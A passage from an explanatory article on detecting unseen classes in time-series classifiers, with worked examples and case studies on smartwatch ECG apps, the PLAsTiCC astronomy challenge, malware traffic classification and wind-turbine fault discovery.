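Belkhouja and colleagues compared the aligned seasonal ratio with plain likelihood, a time-series anomaly detector and likelihood regret on their six main datasets. Likelihood regret partly retrains a generative model on each test sample and measures how much the sample's likelihood rises. The seasonal ratio had the highest AUROC in 70% of the in-domain tests and 73% of the cross-domain tests. They then extended the in-domain comparison with likelihood regret to more UEA datasets. The seasonal ratio did better in 62% of those tests and worse in 22%. The table gives some of the in-domain results.

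| Known dataset | OOD dataset | Aligned seasonal ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cricket | Handwriting | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| ERing | LSST | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| HandMovementDirection | FingerMovements | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| BasicMotions | Cricket | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| StandWalkJump | AtrialFibrillation | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| PenDigits | EigenWorms | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| EigenWorms | ArticularyWordRecognition | 0.66 | 1.00 |

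Belkhouja and colleagues write that likelihood regret always did worse in the in-domain tests, but the StandWalkJump result contradicts this. On BasicMotions, the smartwatch data, the seasonal ratio's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.57 for all seven in-domain partners.

The last row is especially hard to explain. After padding, more than 99% of each supposedly unseen window is zeros, yet the seasonal ratio reached only 0.66. A score that depends on how two models happen to differ could be this erratic.

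Alignment improved the score in 55% of the in-domain tests and 40% of the cross-domain tests. The seasonal ratio was faster than likelihood regret on all six main datasets because it doesn't need retraining for each window. Gungor and colleagues still object that the decomposition and the extra generative models may need more computing resources than a small device has.

### Average shapes and stretched time

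A detector can also compare the incoming signal with an average shape directly, with no neural network involved. *Open Set Recognition for Time Series Classification* does this with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses two series to find their best match. For series a and b, it fills a table with the rule

$$D(i,j)=(a_i-b_j)^2+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series, a and b, by filling in a table. Entry (i, j) is the smallest total distance from matching the first i steps of a with the first j steps of b, and the last entry is the distance between the series. One detection method computes an average series, called a barycenter, for each known class. It then uses the DTW distance and the cross-correlation between each average and a new window to decide whether the window belongs to an unknown class.

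The detector works independently of the classifier, so it can detect differences that the network's features don't preserve. Adding it to an InceptionTime classifier gave an average macro-F1 22% higher than that of existing open-set methods on the 30 original UEA datasets. Macro-F1 depends on the chosen thresholds and on the classifier's errors among known classes, so this gain isn't comparable with the AUROC values for other methods.

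Time warping assumes that differences in speed matter little within a class. This is useful when two people make the same gesture at different speeds, but a disadvantage when speed distinguishes an unseen activity from a known one. If pedalling and walking produced similar arm movements at different rates, warping could remove most of the difference between them. A single average, like the seasonal pattern, also represents a class badly if people perform the activity in several ways.

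### Training on outliers

None of the methods so far requires the classifier to learn from anything outside its label set. Outlier exposure does. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced the method, adds a second set of samples to training and a second term to the loss. In the form that Li and colleagues use,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k(x')\right].$$

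The new term is smallest when the network gives every known class the same probability. If the watch gives a cycling window 0.88 for walking and 0.12 for running, the term is 1.12, compared with 0.69 for equal probabilities, and the next training step lowers the walking logit. But a known window halfway between walking and running can also get equal probabilities, so they cannot distinguish it from cycling.

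Adding an "other" class avoids that ambiguity by giving outliers their own output. The network uses a window's measurements to estimate the probability that the window came from the outlier collection. This equals the probability of an unseen class only if the collection resembles what the device will encounter.

An "other" class may not help the single-feature watch if its training outliers are unlike badminton. Suppose they come from an activity centred at x = −10. If all three classes are equally common and the walking logit is set to 0, ideal training gives running a logit of 4x − 8 and the "other" class a logit of −10x − 50. At x = 10, where badminton lies, these are 32 and −150, so the watch still calls badminton running with near certainty. If the outliers had been centred at 10, the "other" logit would have been 50 and the watch would have rejected badminton.

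Li and colleagues observed this with images. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, therefore treats the extra class as a rough upper limit on how well a detector can do when its designers know the OOD data in advance.

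The paper that introduced outlier exposure reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It uses different outliers for training and testing, and reports that what the network learns carries over to new ones. Li and colleagues partly confirm this. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outlier exposure, detection improved on most collections of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look least like the training outliers. The disagreement is therefore about how similar the training outliers must be to the unseen classes. Most natural images may be similar enough to one another for the method to work on photographs, but time series from different sensors have much less in common.

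Lunardi and colleagues' results support that concern. When testing on near-OOD data, they used other types of signal as training outliers to keep the test data out of training. Outlier exposure with confidence as the score had a near-OOD FPR@95 of 0.726 on UCR and 0.761 on UEA, compared with 0.670 and 0.625 for ordinary training without outliers. Exposure to the wrong outliers apparently made detection worse.

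HyperTF instead uses outliers to train the model to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same outlier, and to give each outlier features unlike those of other outliers and known samples. With Maha++, this lowered the near-OOD FPR@95 on UEA from 0.061 to 0.049. On far-OOD data, where the available outliers were fewer and less varied, the rate rose from 0.033 to 0.042. Mixing samples to create more varied outliers lowered it to 0.030.

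Training on outliers can also harm the classifier. HyperTF's average F1 on known UCR classes fell from 0.825 to 0.791. In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that were altered or came from a different source. Similarly, a watch's network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar movement could become less accurate for a new wearer with an unusual running style.

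Designers without suitable recordings of outliers can create artificial ones from the known classes. McCarthy and colleagues do this to reduce their activity classifier's overconfidence. They note that collecting real outliers takes extra labour, and that outliers generated by a network depend on the quality of its features. If those features miss what distinguishes a new activity, the artificial outliers will probably miss it too. Artificial sensor signals are also hard to check by eye.

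### Setting the threshold

A detector also needs a threshold, and some ways of setting it require OOD samples.

| Detector | Compared with the threshold | How to set the threshold | OOD samples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Maha++, nearest neighbour | Distance from training features | Accept 95% of known samples | None |
| PCA reconstruction | Part of the features left over | Accept 95% of known samples | None |
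| HyperTF | Distance on the sphere | Accept 95% of known samples | Optional, in training |
| Seasonal ratio | Difference from the average ratio | Tune the interval's width for OOD detection accuracy | Yes, in validation |
| DTW averages | Distance and correlation with each average | Limits could come from known samples | None needed in principle |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence | Accept 95% of known samples | Yes, in training |
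| "Other" class | Probability of "other" | Highest class, or accept 95% of known samples | Yes, in training |

For the seasonal ratio, Belkhouja and colleagues set the interval from the mean μ and spread σ of the ratios on known data:

$$[\,\mu-\lambda\sigma,\;\mu+\lambda\sigma\,].$$

Belkhouja and colleagues choose λ to maximise OOD detection accuracy on validation data, which requires OOD samples. Their AUROC values don't depend on λ, but their F1 scores for detection are the highest obtainable with any threshold, and finding that threshold requires knowing which samples are OOD. An interval that holds the middle 95% of the known ratios would avoid this. Belkhouja and colleagues mention such percentage-based intervals, but they would still tune the percentage for OOD detection.

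A threshold meant to accept 95% of known samples must be set on recordings that the network has not trained on. With a nearest-neighbour score, each training window is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Excluding the window itself doesn't fully solve the problem if windows overlap by half, because the next window shares half of its measurements. The distances would still be unusually small, so the threshold would be too strict and the watch would reject too many runs by new wearers. Holding out all the recordings of some participants and using them to set the threshold avoids this.

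The threshold is also less reliable when designers set it with fewer held-out windows. With 100 independent windows, the true share of known windows that the detector accepts has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so that share could be 91% or 99%. With 20 windows, the standard deviation is about 5 points.

OOD samples can influence the choice of detector even when they are not used to set its threshold. Gungor and colleagues did not tune their detectors on OOD data, but they tried features from several layers and used the last hidden layer because it gave the best average results. Anyone who compares several detection scores on a set of unseen classes and keeps the best one has used those classes to design the detector. A fair test then requires a class that was not used to make that choice.

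## What does this mean for systems in use?

Suppose the watch labels 97% of walking and running windows correctly, and 5% of the windows in a day come from other activities. Neither label fits those windows, so the watch gets all of them wrong. If A is the accuracy on known classes and π the share of unseen samples, a classifier that always returns a label has an accuracy in use of

$$A_{\text{use}}=(1-\pi)A .$$

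The watch labels about 92.2% of windows correctly (0.95 × 0.97). The true figure may be lower, because accuracy on known classes can also fall with new wearers or a loose strap. Out of 10,000 windows, the watch mislabels 285 from known activities and 500 from unseen ones. Raising accuracy on known classes to 99% would increase the total only to 94.1%, and raising it to 100% would increase the total to 95%.

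### Calibration and confident errors

Good calibration on known classes does not reveal this loss. Suppose the watch is perfectly calibrated on walking and running, and let r(p) be the share of unseen windows among all windows with confidence p. The chance that such a label is right is then

$$p\,(1-r(p)).$$

A calibration test on known classes includes no windows from unseen classes, so r(p) is zero. In use, if 10% of the windows with confidence 0.99 come from badminton, an unseen class, only about 89% of their labels are right. Engineers could recalibrate the watch on data that includes badminton, but the correction would only suit that activity and that share of windows. It would be wrong for a wearer who never plays badminton or one who takes up rowing.

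A common safeguard is to act only on confident labels. Suppose a confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts 9,000 of the 9,500 windows from known classes, including 90 that are mislabelled, and 300 (60%) of the 500 windows from unseen classes. The 60% is invented, but it is within the range that Zhao and Wang measured for unseen WiFi gestures at the same threshold.

| Labels used | Windows | Wrong, known activity | Wrong, unseen activity | Share wrong |
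|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 285 | 500 | 7.9% |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 9,300 | 90 | 300 | 4.2% |

The threshold removes two thirds of the ordinary mistakes but only 40% of the errors on unseen activities. A test on walking and running alone would have shown an error rate of 1% among accepted labels, a quarter of the real figure. The 300 remaining errors also have high confidence, so a user has little reason to question them.

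The filter can even increase the share of samples from unseen classes. In the UEA audio group that Lunardi and colleagues tested, a threshold that accepted 95% of known samples accepted 97% of unseen ones. If 5% of incoming samples were unseen, they would make up 5.1% of the accepted samples.

### What a flag is worth

A better OOD score reduces the number of windows from unseen activities that are accepted as known, but when unseen activities are rare, most flagged windows still come from known ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 windows come from unseen activities and the threshold accepts 95% of the other 99,000, the detector flags 4,950 known windows, however many unseen ones it catches. The table uses two near-OOD error rates that Lunardi and colleagues report for the UEA archive and adds an ideal detector that catches every unseen window.

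| Detector | FPR@95 | Unseen windows accepted | Unseen windows flagged | Known windows flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.625 | 625 | 375 | 4,950 | 7% |
| HyperTF trained with outliers | 0.049 | 49 | 951 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |

Both rates are averages over pairs of benchmark datasets, not field measurements. HyperTF would probably do worse on a new activity recorded by the same watch.

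At ten seconds per window, 100,000 windows are 278 hours of recording. The better detector would raise about 21 flags an hour, of which three or four would be right. Accepting 99% of known windows instead of 95% would cut the false flags to 990 in total, but more unseen windows would pass, and FPR@95 does not measure how many. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common unseen activities are. If they made up 10% of the windows, 68% of the better detector's flags would be right.

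### Heart rhythms on a smartwatch

Some of the clearest examples of classes missing from the training labels come from medicine. *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems* (Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021) lists handling unknown conditions among the needs that keep AI out of daily practice, using the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as its example. *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that deep networks for ECGs do well on the heart diseases in their training data and poorly on others.

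Millions of people can now record an ECG with a watch. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180044)*, the US regulator's account of the Apple Watch ECG app, lists three outputs. "Sinus rhythm" is the normal heartbeat, and "atrial fibrillation" is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The third, "inconclusive", covers high and low heart rates, other arrhythmias and poor recordings, so the app does not have to give every recording one of the two rhythm labels.

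Smartwatches still label some arrhythmias as a different rhythm. Apple's instructions define a sinus rhythm result as a uniform rhythm of 50 to 100 beats a minute. In atrial flutter, the upper chambers of the heart beat very fast, but the pulse can stay regular and meet that definition. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues, 2022) explains that smartwatch algorithms rely mainly on the spacing of the beats. They usually classify a perfectly steady rhythm as sinus rhythm and an irregular one as atrial fibrillation, without examining the upper chambers. The manufacturers keep the algorithms secret, but if this account is right, a simple rule about regularity is enough to produce the error, without a neural network or softmax.

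Cardiologists in Bordeaux tested the app on 734 hospital patients. According to MDedge's *AFib detection by smartwatch challenging in some patients*, 154 had atrial fibrillation and 33 had atrial flutter or atrial tachycardia, another fast rhythm. The results combine the two groups. Of these 187 patients, the app classified 129 as having atrial fibrillation and 17 as having sinus rhythm, and gave no classification for 41.

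The publisher's account, *Are smartwatch health apps to detect atrial fibrillation smart enough?* (2022), calls the app's identification of flutter and atrial tachycardia very poor and says the app recognised 78% of patients with atrial fibrillation. If the 78% refers to the 154 patients, it accounts for about 120 of the 129 correct results, so only about nine of the 33 patients with the other two rhythms would have received an atrial fibrillation result. The remaining 24 or so would have received either sinus rhythm or a refusal, but the counts do not show how many got each. The difference matters because a missed arrhythmia can bring false reassurance and delay treatment, as Abu-Alrub and colleagues warn.

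Errors also occur in the other direction. *Improving Automatic Smartwatch Electrocardiogram Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Velraeds, Strik et al., 2023) shows a recording from a patient in sinus rhythm whose extra, early heartbeats made the spacing between beats irregular. The watch diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The underlying rhythm is still sinus, so whether this recording is OOD depends on how finely the labels divide heart rhythms. Such a misdiagnosis can cause the patient anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests and inappropriate treatment.

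### Exploding stars missing from the training set

In 2018, astronomers deliberately included unseen classes in a public competition, the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC). It simulated three years of observations like those planned for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Each sample is a light curve, which records the brightness of one object over time through six colour filters. Competitors received about 8,000 labelled objects from 14 classes and had to classify 3.5 million others.

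The test data also contained 13,087 objects of four types that the organisers had left out of the training set (Hložek, Ponder and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)*). Three of the four types have light curves like those of supernovae, which are exploding stars. In the fourth, the gravity of a pair of objects briefly magnifies a star behind them. Competitors had to give every object a probability for a fifteenth class, "Other". The data description, *The Photometric LSST Astronomical Time-series Classification Challenge (PLAsTiCC)* (2018), said only that this class was for objects nobody had yet observed.

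The unseen objects made up 0.4% of the test data but counted for 10% of the score, a form of cross-entropy that weighted some classes more heavily. None of the three winning teams trained a model to recognise them. Kyle Boone, who came first, calculated the probability of "Other" as a weighted average of the probabilities of several supernova classes. Boone chose the weights by submitting different versions and comparing their scores on the public leaderboard, which were based on a third of the test data. Every leading team that explained its handling of "Other" used the leaderboard this way.

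The three winners rated "Other" the most probable class for most unseen objects, but they also often gave these objects a substantial probability of being type II or type Ibc supernovae, which were known classes. Conversely, Boone's formula gave real type Ibc supernovae a considerable probability of being "Other". Without the unseen objects, the first and second entries would have swapped places.

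These results are probably better than a real survey could achieve, because the leaderboard scores depended on the true labels of the unseen objects and so gave competitors feedback that no telescope can provide. Hložek and colleagues expect millions of alerts a night, and astronomers can confirm the type of only a small fraction by analysing the object's light in detail. A new kind of explosion labelled as an ordinary supernova may never get that analysis. But flagging 5% of known objects as possibly new would add 50,000 false candidates for every million alerts.

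### New traffic on a network

Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on out-of-distribution data. Each sample is an internet connection described by the size and direction of 100 packets, which makes it a time series with two channels. A convolutional network with the labels "benign" and "malware" had an accuracy of 98%, which fell to 73% when the researchers added types of malware missing from training. The accuracy of another network, trained to recognise eight kinds of application, fell from 94% to 74% when they added traffic from a different collection.

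The formula for accuracy in use can explain both falls. If accuracy on known traffic stayed the same, unseen traffic must have made up about 26% of the malware test and 21% of the application test. The rejection rates that Meiri and colleagues report give almost the same shares. Unseen traffic might be much rarer on a real network, and overall accuracy would then fall less, but the classifier would still give each unseen connection a wrong label.

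In the malware test, the type of error matters more than the number of errors. Meiri and colleagues added ODIN, the detector that adjusts the confidence score, and obtained the best accuracy by rejecting 31% of all traffic. ODIN still missed 661 unseen connections, and the network labelled 659 of them benign. The network is meant to find malware, so this is close to the worst possible outcome. Some of those labels may have been right, because the unseen collection is described as containing added benign traffic as well as malware.

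A new type of malware is arguably not an unseen class for this network, since "malware" is one of its two labels. On that view, the network could have given the correct label but gave the other one. The harm to an operator would be the same whether or not the class counts as unseen.

### How silent errors spread

Systems often use a label to decide what to do next, and a wrong label can prevent anyone from discovering the mistake. If the watch labels a fall as running, an alarm that responds only to the label "fall" does not sound. Similarly, a connection labelled benign passes without inspection.

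The trial in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* shows this effect in people's behaviour. After treatment for atrial fibrillation, patients recorded their own ECGs with a smartwatch and sent some of them in for review. They sent a smaller share of the recordings the watch labelled sinus rhythm than of those it labelled atrial fibrillation, high heart rate or inconclusive. Experts agreed with about 95% of the 276 sinus rhythm labels they checked, which leaves about 14 recordings with some other rhythm. Similar errors among the recordings that patients did not send would have gone unnoticed.

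Logs can look normal too. An hour of badminton labelled as running appears in the wearer's history as an hour's run. Average confidence may also fall too little for an engineer to notice. Zhao and Wang's gesture classifier averaged about 0.91 confidence on known gestures and 0.80 on unseen ones, so if 5% of gestures were unseen, the overall average would fall to 0.9045. That drop is smaller than the difference between networks they trained from different random starting points.

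Misclassifications can become permanent when engineers reuse predictions as training labels, a practice called pseudo-labelling. Any object of an unseen type that enters the training set with a known label trains the classifier to repeat the mistake. The team that finished eighth in PLAsTiCC added test objects to its training data with their predicted labels. Hložek and colleagues do not report whether this affected the unseen types.

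Pseudo-labelling can also disable a detector. In the single-feature example, running windows have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while badminton windows have a mean of 10. A Mahalanobis-distance detector that accepts 95% of running windows rejects nearly all badminton windows. Suppose engineers refit it on 3,000 running windows and 300 badminton windows that the watch has labelled running.

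| | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of "running" | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of "running" | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score of a typical badminton window | 36 | 7.5 |
| Threshold that accepts 95% of "running" | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Badminton windows accepted | Almost none | 45% |

The badminton windows shift the mean towards themselves, increase the spread and raise the threshold. If the engineers also test the new version on labels the watch produced, they will count each accepted badminton window as a correct "running" label.

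### Giving the system a way to refuse

Designers can limit the harm from confident misclassification by adding an output for "unknown". *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* recommends a separate yes-or-no output for each heart rhythm, although a rhythm absent from the training data can still trigger one of them.

A classifier's refusal to assign a label is more useful if it comes with a reason. The FDA's summary divides the ECG app's inconclusive results into those caused by unreadable signals and those caused by the heart's rate or rhythm. A wearer can retake a poor recording, but retaking a good recording of an unusual rhythm may only delay a visit to the doctor.

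Refusals also leave some patients without an automatic diagnosis, about one in five in the Bordeaux study. MDedge reports that the app recognised 69% of the arrhythmias in the atrial group when refusals counted as errors and 88% when the researchers left them out. Neither figure is enough alone, because a device could score very high on the recordings it accepts by refusing nearly all the others. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, which pools several studies, found that smartwatch algorithms left 17% of recordings unclassified while human readers found only 3% unreadable, so many refusals come from the limits of the algorithm rather than from the recording.

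Velraeds and colleagues took the opposite approach, with an algorithm that always gives an answer. It looks for repeating patterns within an irregular heartbeat and labels each recording either "atrial fibrillation" or "not atrial fibrillation". The algorithm correctly classified 19 of 25 test recordings that the Apple Watch had marked inconclusive. Every rhythm fits one of the two labels, so nothing is OOD under the label definition. However, a patient with atrial flutter could be correctly labelled "not atrial fibrillation" and still need treatment.

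How often a classifier should refuse to label a sample depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Meiri and colleagues compared ODIN with GradBP, which measures how strongly a sample would change the network if training continued. The table shows the results of their malware test.

| Share of all traffic rejected | Unseen caught, ODIN | Known rejected, ODIN | Unseen caught, GradBP | Known rejected, GradBP |
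|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 33% |

When a system rejects 10% of traffic, GradBP and ODIN perform equally, but at 50% GradBP misses far fewer unseen connections. ODIN did better in the application test, where it caught 92% of unseen traffic at 50%, against 84% for GradBP. A company that can reject only 10% of its traffic has no reason to prefer either method, and both would miss most of the unseen connections.

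### After the refusal

Flagging an input as unknown protects people only if the system has a sensible fallback. The watch could record "unknown activity", leave the period out of its exercise totals and keep the measurements for later. A fall monitor could ask the wearer whether they need help. Older network inspection tools put unrecognised traffic in a category called "other", and network operators could restrict that traffic's access or inspect it more slowly and thoroughly. Most flags may be wrong, so designers have to choose a fallback that does little harm when they are.

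People can review some of the flags if there are enough reviewers. At 30 seconds each, the 5,901 flags from the better detector in the 100,000-window example would take 49 hours to review. Reviewers also need a signal they can interpret. In the Bordeaux study, heart specialists reading the watch's recordings recognised 97% of patients with atrial fibrillation, while the app recognised 78%. But Abu-Alrub and colleagues found that experts could not interpret 15% of the recordings from one brand of watch. A window of wrist acceleration is even harder to interpret, so a reviewer might need to ask the wearer what they were doing.

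Reviewing only the flagged windows doesn't show how many windows from unseen activities were accepted. Engineers can estimate that number by checking a random sample of accepted windows against a diary or video. With confidence as the score, a sample of 1,000 would contain about seven windows from unseen activities on average, enough to show that there is a problem. With the better detector, a sample of the same size would more often than not contain none, even though 49 had been accepted.

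### Tests with withheld classes

Before releasing a system, engineers can test it on a known class that they left out of training. They must also leave that class out when they fit the detector and set the threshold. The result can depend heavily on which class they withhold, as it did for McCarthy and colleagues, so testing one class is not enough. Withholding each class in turn gives a range of results, and the worst ones show which kinds of new activity the system is likely to miss. The most useful figures are those measured at the threshold the device will use, such as how many unseen windows get a known label and how many false flags a wearer sees each hour.

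PLAsTiCC shows how easily a test can lose its value. All ten leading teams whose scores Hložek and colleagues list did worse on the hidden two thirds of the test data than on the public third. The decline was small, but both parts contained the same four unseen types, so even the final scores did not measure how the methods would handle a fifth. A stricter test would have kept at least one of the unseen types out of the public part.

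A withheld-class test also evaluates a slightly different classifier from the one that users receive. Engineers normally train the final version on every class they have, which changes its features and thresholds. The test is therefore evidence about the training method, so engineers still need to monitor the final classifier.

### Finding new classes among rejected samples

Rejected samples can reveal which labels are missing. If many of them resemble one another, they may come from a single new activity or fault. Sorting them is hard because 84% of the better detector's flags in the 100,000-window example are known windows. A large group may be a known activity, such as running, recorded with a loose strap. The rejected samples also exclude unseen windows that the detector accepted as known.

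Huang and Shah, in *Partially Supervised Classification for Industrial System using Deep Neural Network*, tested this on wind turbines. They used 137 recordings from six sensor channels, each showing one of four types of failure, and gave their network labels for only two or three of the types. Ordinary classifiers did poorly because they could only assign the other failures to one of the labeled types. In practice, that mistake could send a repair crew to the wrong part.

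Huang and Shah's network compresses each recording and then reconstructs it with several decoders, one for each known failure and one for each suspected new one. The decoder with the smallest error determines the class. When one failure type was missing, adding an OOD detector to an ordinary classifier worked about as well. When two were missing, the detector put both into a single "new" group, while the network could separate them. The network needs unlabelled examples of the new failures during training, so it can sort a backlog of recordings but could not recognise the first occurrence of a new fault. Someone also has to specify how many types to look for.

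In *TGCD*, Gautam, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on six public datasets with 15 to 60 classes. They fine-tuned the pretrained network MOMENT on labelled samples of some classes and unlabelled samples of all classes. The training method assumes that features change more over the course of a sample when its class is new. Accuracy on the unseen classes ranged from 57% to 92%.

Those figures are probably too favourable for a system in use. The groups of samples have no class names, so the evaluation matches them to true classes in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. A single matching would put overall accuracy between the accuracy on known classes and the accuracy on unseen classes, but on five of the six datasets it is lower than both. Gautam and colleagues therefore presumably matched the groups separately for each figure. A system in use needs one set of names for all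 its classes, so the overall accuracy, between 56% and 80%, is more relevant.

A person still has to examine each group and decide whether it is a new class, an unusual form of an old one or a sensor fault. For a new class, engineers can collect more examples, add a label and retrain the classifier. They then need to repeat the withheld-class tests, because a new label can change how well the system detects everything else, as it did when cycling became a known activity in the MHEALTH tests.
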